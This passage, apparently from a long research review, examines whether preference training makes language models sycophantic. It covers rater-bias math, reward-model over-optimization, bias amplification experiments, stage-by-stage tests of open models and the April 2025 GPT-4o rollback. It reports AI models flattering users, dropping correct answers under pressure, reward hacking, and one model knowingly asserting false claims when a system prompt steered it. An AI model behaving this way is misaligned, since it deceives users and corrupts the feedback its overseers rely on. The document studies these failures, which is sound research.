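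Here *y*₁ is a random agreeing answer and *y*₀ a random correction, both from the starting policy. The quantity in brackets is the log-odds that raters choose agreement, which is zero if they split evenly, positive if they favor agreement and negative if they favor the correction. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two rewards. *B*, the average over all mixed pairs, is therefore the average reward gap, and under weak pressure its sign determines whether agreement grows.

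It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose the model has one way of agreeing that 2,047 is prime and ten equally likely ways of correcting the user. Raters choose the agreeing answer over nine of the corrections 60% of the time. The tenth correction shows that 23 × 89 = 2,047, and against that one they choose agreement only 2% of the time. Over all the mixed pairs, raters choose agreement 54% of the time. But the log-odds are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −3.89 for the tenth, so

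$$B = 0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 3.892 \approx -0.02$$

The average is slightly negative, and training does not amplify agreement. The tenth correction also has by far the highest reward, so stronger optimization pressure quickly shifts the model toward it. Agreement falls from 30% to about 0.2% at β = 2.

Best-of-N gives a different result with the same raters because it selects by rank, so the size of the tenth correction's lead has no effect. The agreeing answer still outranks the other nine corrections, and best-of-4 raises agreement from 30% to 59%. Agreement stays above 30% until N reaches 17, by which point the draws usually include the tenth correction.

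This limits what the surveys of preference data can show. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, counted how often people chose the more agreeable answer. Such a count can be positive while *B* is negative, because it weights narrow and overwhelming preferences equally.

The link between *B* and the reward gap also requires that a single score per answer can explain all the raters' choices, but real choices may not be that consistent. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, *a* to *d*, in which *a* beats *c* 41% of the time and *c* beats *d* 6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, *a* should then beat *d* about 4% of the time, but in their example it does so 13% of the time. With enough such inconsistencies, *B* is +0.32 even though the best-fitting reward model scores agreement slightly below correction.

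A large enough bias survives this problem. If all the relevant probabilities, both the raters' and the reward model's, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, then the reward gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

With δ = 0.1, a *B* of 0.5 guarantees a gap in favor of agreement as long as the average error is below 4.5 percentage points.

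Shapira and colleagues interpret a positive *B* as a systematic bias in the raters and conjecture that this bias is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

### What open reward models favor

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement in practice, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the user responds to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user's position and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first.

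Three open reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" prompts. It was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were no better.

The same result means that the reward favored correction on 60% to 70% of prompts, where optimization should make a model less sycophantic. The overall effect depends not just on the share of prompts with a gap, but also on the size of the gaps and how often the model agrees before optimization.

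Some of the gaps may have little to do with agreement. The instructions for the two kinds of answer could also have changed their style, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to a more encouraging or assertive tone. They did not control for length. Some of the prompts also contain no false belief. One asks for the model's favorite color, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer, so agreeing would not be a fault.

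*One Bias After Another* ran a stricter test on five reward models, four of them more recent. For each model, it kept only the questions on which the model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored that answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. The oldest model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. Larger size seemed to help. Of two models from the same developer, built on the same family of language models, the one with 0.6 billion parameters favored the user's wrong answer 43% of the time and the one with 8 billion did so 24% of the time.

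Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, then applied best-of-N to a different model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction.

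This result is less surprising because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. Still, the researchers had measured the gap on answers written on instruction, and it correctly predicted the direction of change for a model answering normally. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, though this compares only one pair of models.

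### Errors that the raters do not share

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them and an optimizer that finds the exact solution for every prompt. The best-of-N formula does not need the last assumption, since it describes the sampling exactly. A real reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it makes mistakes of its own. Optimization amplifies these mistakes as well as the rater bias, which leads to over-optimization.

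*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

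The gold score rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant *a* reflects the early improvement and *b* the damage that builds up as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, chosen here for illustration, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers.

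Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance from its start as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, because it kept the policy closer to its start but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

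For the gold reward to fall, the learned reward's errors must favor particular kinds of answers or be unusually large for a few. Random error alone is not enough. If the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise both follow a bell curve, the gold reward keeps rising with the learned one, only more slowly. It rises half as fast if the gold reward and the noise vary equally. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the opposite extreme, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm. An imperfect reward can therefore make the gold reward rise and then fall, rise steadily, or fall immediately, depending on where its errors lie.

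Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on the comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can begin to fall before training completes one pass through the data.

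Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* can improve the gold reward by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\left\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\right\}}$$

where σ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers and *p* is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization.

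The formula also implies diminishing returns from extra data. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. Over that range, the square root of log *M* grows by only about 40%. A curve of this shape explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score, both for best-of-N and for the exponential reweighting described above, including when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit about equally well.

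In all these experiments, the gold score stands in for the human reward. If human raters favor agreement, a gold model that imitates them will too, and the gold score can keep rising as the policy becomes more sycophantic. More comparisons limit over-optimization but do not remove that bias.

Over-optimization remains a problem with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, grading each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its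 peak.

Yang and colleagues point out that a judge who is always too strict or too generous by the same amount could not make the two curves move in opposite directions, although a judge whose errors change along with the answers could. As further evidence of reward hacking, they note that the trained model's answers became more uniform and relied on templates.

### When the model shapes its own training data

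In RLHF, raters can only choose among the answers they are shown, which usually come from the model in training or an earlier version of it. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can amplify a behavior that no rater wants. If a model's best answers happen to contain an unwanted feature, raters will choose those answers for their quality. The comparisons don't record why an answer won, so the reward model may learn to reward the feature too, as can happen with jargon. The model does not need to intend this or know about its training, despite the name "alignment tampering".

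The researchers deliberately built such a model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it would write either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers formed a pair. In 41% of these pairs only the winner mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the loser did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1%.

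When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on its rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Under both PPO and direct preference optimization, the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

A better reward model did not prevent this. The researchers repeated the best-of-N test with four reward models from other developers. All four favored answers without the word when the content was similar, but the word still became more common as N grew. Shapira and colleagues' covariance condition explains why. Among this model's answers, those with the word were better, so they received higher rewards even though the word itself did not raise the reward. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer about equally good,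 the effect disappeared. When the answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%.

The biased comparisons can also affect a model that lacks the original pairing of quality and bias. Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary models with PPO, using reward models that had learned from the biased data. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate best-of-N test, mixing 5% biased pairs into ordinary data produced amplification, but smaller amounts did not.

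The researchers also tested nine more serious biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and stated wishes for self-preservation, and best-of-N amplified all nine. Collecting new comparisons from the trained model eventually helped, because once nearly every answer contained the bias, the bias no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. By the fifth round, both the bias and the quality of the answers were growing much more slowly.

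Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between quality and bias and leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. They did not test sycophancy. If a model happened to explain itself better when agreeing with users than when correcting them, raters who cared only about good explanations would choose the agreeing answers more often. The mixed-pair statistic would then be positive, and training would increase agreement, even though the raters had no preference for agreement itself.

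## Whether RLHF makes models more sycophantic

Testing a finished assistant can show that it is sycophantic, but not how it became so. To find out whether RLHF is responsible, researchers need to compare the model before and after it, but most developers release only the finished version. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) complain in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that papers on sycophancy often repeat that preference training causes it without checking the earlier stages of training.

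### Four tests from 2023

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants that were current in 2023, all trained with human feedback: Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat.

In one test, researchers asked AI assistants for feedback on a math solution, an argument or a poem. They asked first with no hint of the user's opinion, then again with a remark such as "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem", or a statement that the user had or had not written it. GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. The assistants tended to give more positive feedback on texts the user liked or had written, and harsher feedback on texts the user disliked.

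In another test, researchers challenged the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, apologized when challenged, and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants that admitted a mistake did not always change their answer, so the researchers counted changed answers separately. Assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after saying they were highly confident.

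To test the effect of stated beliefs, the researchers had the user suggest an answer and add "but I'm really not sure." A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

In the last test, the user credited 15 famous poems to the wrong poets. For example, the user might ask for an analysis of John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath. The assistants often discussed the poem as the wrong poet's work without correcting the user, although each could identify the real author when asked.

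The poem test is the easiest to interpret, because the researchers had checked that the assistant knew the right answer. Tests in which a user challenges the model are harder to interpret, because the challenge gives the model some reason to reconsider. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that how far a model should defer is a nuanced question. The four tests showed that sycophancy was common in models trained with RLHF, but they did not establish the cause, because none of them compared an assistant with its own earlier versions.

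### Measurements of newer models

OpenAI reported significant progress in "minimizing sycophancy" when it released GPT-5 in 2025, but the behavior did not disappear. Garattoni's *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes* describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich slipped small errors into 504 math problems. GPT-5 accepted the errors in 29% of tests, sometimes inventing calculations to make the numbers work. This was the lowest rate of any model in the experiment, and the highest was DeepSeek 3.1's, at 70%. Some of these failures may reflect weak mathematics, since a model that does not notice an error will also accept it.

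Models have also sided with users in personal conflicts. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a March 2026 study in *Science* of 11 models, including GPT-5. The study used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from posters the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. Across all the study's material, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The forum's verdict is an imperfect standard, but harsh Reddit users alone probably don't explain a gap this large.

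Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. From a random sample of 1 million conversations in March and April 2026, the company identified about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader checked these for signs of sycophancy such as unearned praise and giving way when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not.

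Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems, with another copy of Claude grading the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it also improved on other topics. The test was demanding because the models had to continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had already flattered the user. But the grader was also a Claude model, and because much else changes between models, Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training data contributed.

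Anthropic's system cards, which describe how it tested its models, show further improvement. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reported that the model was less sycophantic than earlier releases. The result comes from about 4,100 sessions in which one model probed Mythos 5.1 and another scored its behavior. Sycophancy here meant excessive praise, agreement or contrition that nobody had asked for. The scores depend on which scenarios the test includes, so Anthropic warns that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

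A model can improve on this measure and still assert false claims under other kinds of pressure. Mythos 5.1 contradicted its own stated beliefs more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) steered it to do so. For instance, it would write that the moon landing was faked after noting in its reasoning that this was false but seemed harmless.

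Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (2026) reports on a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had grown, including a tendency to agree with users. Anthropic's comparisons cover only its own models and use its own tests, so both findings could be right.

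### The 2022 evaluations and a dispute about base models

The best-known early evidence on what causes sycophancy comes from a 2022 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, who had language models write test questions about many kinds of behavior, including power-seeking. In the sycophancy questions, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on an issue in politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about half the time. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, according to a summary of the results by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

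According to Yao and colleagues, the study found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. The rates were similar at every number of reinforcement learning steps, including zero. People often cite the study as evidence that RLHF causes sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues credit it with the hypothesis that flaws in human preferences are to blame, but its measurements do not support that reading.

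The blogger nostalgebraist was startled that base models, which only predict text, would be so sure that this particular assistant would agree with its user when nothing else in the prompt suggested it. In 2023, nostalgebraist put the questions about language research to a range of OpenAI models. The base models agreed with the user close to 50% of the time, whatever their size. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, agreed 53.7% of the time.

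Two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, agreed far more often. The earlier text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002. Reinforcement learning cannot explain that difference, because OpenAI made both models by supervised fine-tuning. Human approval could still have influenced the result, because the training data included model answers that people had rated highly.

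Perez suggested that the two analyses might differ because his team had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was more probable, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of that answer. A model that gives the agreeing answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% by the average and 100% by the count. But when nostalgebraist recalculated the results as a count, they barely changed.

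The prompts also differed. Anthropic's ended with the start of a reply, "I believe the best answer is", for the model to complete. Adding those words raised davinci's rate to 56.7% and lowered that of a newer base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Another possibility was that Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF was not a true base model, because the company had sometimes trained models to imitate a polite assistant before reinforcement learning. Perez replied that his team had not done so in this study.

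The remaining possible explanation is that the models themselves differ. Anthropic had not released its base models, so outsiders could not run the same test on them. Base models are trained on different collections of text, and one trained on many discussions among like-minded people might predict more agreement than one trained on many arguments. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the difference.

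Later results make it less likely that the finding was specific to Anthropic. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found sycophancy in Google's PaLM base models with 62 billion or more parameters, and more of it after supervised training on instructions. Yang and colleagues gave the 2022 questions to three open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all three agreed with the user about 72% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with nostalgebraist's, because they had a language model judge written answers instead of comparing probabilities. But it is well above the 50% expected if the user's views had no effect, and none of the three models had been trained with reinforcement learning.

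### Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. During training, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's taste and repeated the user's mistakes about poems. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

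They also used best-of-N sampling to isolate the effect of the reward model. An earlier Claude model, trained only to be helpful, wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 answers. As N grew, the selected answers became less likely to repeat mistakes about poems or follow the user's stated beliefs. On the poem test, the same reward model was therefore associated with more sycophancy in one procedure and less in the other, though the two procedures started from different models and used different prompts. This fits Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which the effect of optimization depends on which answers the starting model gives and how the reward ranks them.

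Sycophancy can fall even when the reward model is flawed. The researchers made a second version of the reward model by placing a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Choosing answers with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than choosing them with the original, so the original must have been passing over some less sycophantic answers.

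In the misconception test, at least one of the 4,096 replies to most misconceptions was truthful, even though the model writing them had instructions to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, a judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one would still have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. Claude 2's reward model chose one about 75% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

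Whether RLHF causes sycophancy therefore depends partly on what the trained model is compared with. Optimizing against the reward model could make answers more honest than they were before, but it left in place sycophancy that a reward placing more value on truth would have reduced. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning should have removed sycophancy if the reward had strongly discouraged it, but sycophancy remained.

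These results come from one company's reward model, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. Humans judged helpfulness and AI judged harmlessness, so any reward for agreement more likely came from the human judgments. But the experiment did not include a second reward model trained without them to test this.

### Open models at each stage of training

A few developers publish versions of their models from each stage of training, so researchers can see when sycophancy appears. Yang and colleagues tested three such families: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They used the 2022 opinion questions and two newer tests. SycEval measures how often a model gives up a correct answer about mathematics or medicine as the user argues against it. ELEPHANT measures whether a model giving personal advice validates users, avoids direct guidance and accepts their assumptions. The table gives the sycophancy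 score in percent at each stage.

| Test and model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
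| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged. The largest increases came before preference training. On ELEPHANT, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. For SmolLM3's opinions, most of the rise happened during mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

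The largest later increase also came from training that did not use preferences. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its last stage, which used reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. Yang and colleagues do not explain why rewarding correct answers would have this effect.

Yao and colleagues reached a more divided conclusion, because they separated two reasons why a model might change its answer. A suggestion may influence the model strongly, or the model may have held its answer only weakly. They defined the model's lead as

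$$\text{lead} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

and the push as the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead. The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose that a model gives "not prime" a probability of 80% and "prime" 20%, a lead of about 1.4. A push of 2 reverses the order and leaves "not prime" at 35%. If the model had started at 99% to 1%, a lead of 4.6, the same push would leave "not prime" at 93%, and the answer would stay the same.

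Training after the base stage made the typical lead about 2 to 20 times as large. As a result, when the suggestion came before the question, the trained models changed their answers less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard. Counting only changed answers would therefore make the trained models look more independent. In three of the five model families, training increased the push from a user's or a professor's opinion severalfold.

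By contrast, the trained models backed down more often than the base models when the user objected after they had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models gave up at most about a fifth of even their least firmly held correct answers, while the released models gave up more than half of theirs. Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied with "I think the answer is" and a wrong option, the trained models switched on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. How firmly they had held the original answer made almost no difference for several of them, which suggests that they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

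In Tülu 3, this readiness to back down was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every training stage.

The two studies seem to disagree about base models, since Yang and colleagues found that these often gave up correct answers under pressure. The wording of the user's objections probably explains much of the disagreement. Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 base model from which Tülu 3 was developed. Yao and colleagues found that it mostly kept its answer when the user simply objected, but switched about half the time when the user named another option. In SycEval, where the user's objections escalate to arguments and citations, it scored 59%. The conversational format also matters, because base models are not built for it. Yao and colleagues had to drop one base model from this part of their study when it stopped giving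 usable answers.

### How much the earlier stages explain

These stage-by-stage results suggest that RLHF is not the main source of sycophancy in the open models. The tendency to follow opinions and claims in the prompt comes from pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning adds much of the flattery and readiness to back down. Preference training then modestly increases or decreases sycophancy.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They compared a model's internal activity when it gave agreeing and disagreeing answers to the opinion questions, and treated the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding this direction to the model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic in open-ended answers, but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training example activated the direction. On average, fine-tuning and preference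 data scored similarly in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, while preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets.

However, the number of examples is a weak guide to their influence. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce an answer, whereas preference training uses the difference between two answers. In all three families, the chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones. The highest-scoring examples also tended to contain words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Yang and colleagues present the analysis as suggestive and do not claim it establishes a cause.

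A larger limitation is that all three model families learned from preferences through direct preference optimization or a variant of it, without the separate reward model used in early RLHF. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a developer fits a reward model to human choices and optimizes hard against it, as Anthropic did for Claude 2. Some scores also had little room to rise. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training.

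RLHF could also have affected these models indirectly. Much of their fine-tuning data consists of answers written by larger commercial models that had gone through preference training. If RLHF had made those models more flattering, the smaller ones could have learned to flatter by imitating them, and in the tests this would look like an effect of supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. As a first check, they scored a collection of human preference data from Stanford and found that it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data of the three model families. This check measured the texts people chose between, but not what a reward model would learn from their choices.

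A cleaner experiment would start with a model fine-tuned only on text written by people, then train one copy with rewards based on human comparisons and another with rewards for verified accuracy. Both copies would start with whatever sycophancy the earlier training produced, so a difference between them would have to come from the reward.

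## What happens when users' own ratings are the reward

In most of the research so far, paid annotators judged answers to other people's questions. Chatbot companies can also collect ratings from the users who asked the questions, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. These ratings cost almost nothing, and the companies have a commercial interest in models that their users like.

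### How users differ from annotators

Suppose a user is sure, wrongly, that 2,047 is prime and asks a chatbot to confirm it. An annotator reading the exchange has no stake in the answer and may have instructions to check it. But to the user, a confirmation looks accurate and a correction may feel like criticism.

Users also tend to rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Someone who follows bad advice may regret it a month later, but by then the thumbs-up is in the training data. And users see only part of what the model did. When an assistant books a flight, the user reads its final message but not the commands it sent to other software. Annotators can also rush and miss hidden steps, but a developer can give them more time, reference material and a full record of the model's actions.

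*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model also has more information about a user than about an annotator. It usually has none about the annotator, so it can only learn behavior that works on annotators in general. But a user reveals opinions, moods and weaknesses in the conversation, and the model can adapt to them.

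Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, whereas users rate a single answer, if any. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart, or "Love" reaction, to about 0.1% of its messages. It can be hard to tell whether a heart is for the last message or the whole conversation.

Losing the comparison between two answers seems to matter less. Han and colleagues kept one random answer from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data and labeled it only as chosen or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers predicted preferences about 3% less accurately than one trained on the pairs.

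### The author-coupling conjecture

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor answers that agree with a false belief. A rater may choose the more supportive answer out of consideration for the user, without sharing the belief. Or the rater may share it and choose the answer that looks correct, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

If raters favor answers that match their own beliefs, the choice of raters should affect which answers are rewarded. Suppose that people who wrongly believe 2,047 is prime choose an agreeing answer over a correction 80% of the time, and that everyone else does so 20% of the time. If one in ten independent raters holds the belief, raters choose the agreeing answer in 26% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to their choices scores the correction about 1.0 points higher. If the users who asked the question rate the answers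 instead, and all of them hold the belief, they choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and the reward model scores it about 1.4 points higher than the correction.

Shapira and colleagues use the term "author-coupled labeling" for cases where the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers. They conjecture that it produces more sycophantic rewards and models than independent labeling. The difference would be smaller if raters favor agreement mostly because it seems considerate, since an independent rater can also prefer answers that are considerate to the user.

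Nobody seems to have published a direct test. To run one, researchers would need to have both the users who asked the questions and a group of strangers rate the same answers, then train a separate model on each set of ratings.

The closest evidence is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of preference datasets, and it is mixed. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, stood out for rewarding agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. But on contested factual claims, they favored agreement slightly less (7.8 points) than hh-rlhf's crowd-workers did (9.8 points). The datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions, and the researchers did not train a model on any of them.

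It is unclear whether hh-rlhf counts as independent labeling. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe its crowd-workers as playing the part of users, while Williams and colleagues treat them as people who talked with the model themselves. If the workers did talk with the model, they were rating answers to their own messages, though those messages may not have expressed beliefs they held.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

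The best-known case of training on user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. By April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28. The restoration took about 24 hours.

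Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". On May 2, it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which acknowledged that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

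According to the longer account, OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

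Adding one reward can weaken another. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement with a false claim 0.5 points below a correction, while a reward based on user ratings scores it 1 point above. If the primary reward has 90% of the total weight, agreement's combined score is 0.35 points below the correction's. If that share falls to 60%, agreement scores 0.1 points higher, so training now favors it, even though the primary reward itself still penalizes agreement by the same amount. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

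OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI thought that each might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined. It has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time. OpenAI's two accounts also leave the role of the ratings somewhat unclear. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second presents the reward based on that feedback as new in this update.

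Memory plausibly contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make it worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. When a one-paragraph profile of the user directly preceded the message, the models agreed inappropriately 7 percentage points more often on average. A profile of a different person made little difference. The profiles were fictional and the experiment involved no training, so it shows only that information about a user can increase sycophancy in a finished model.

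OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

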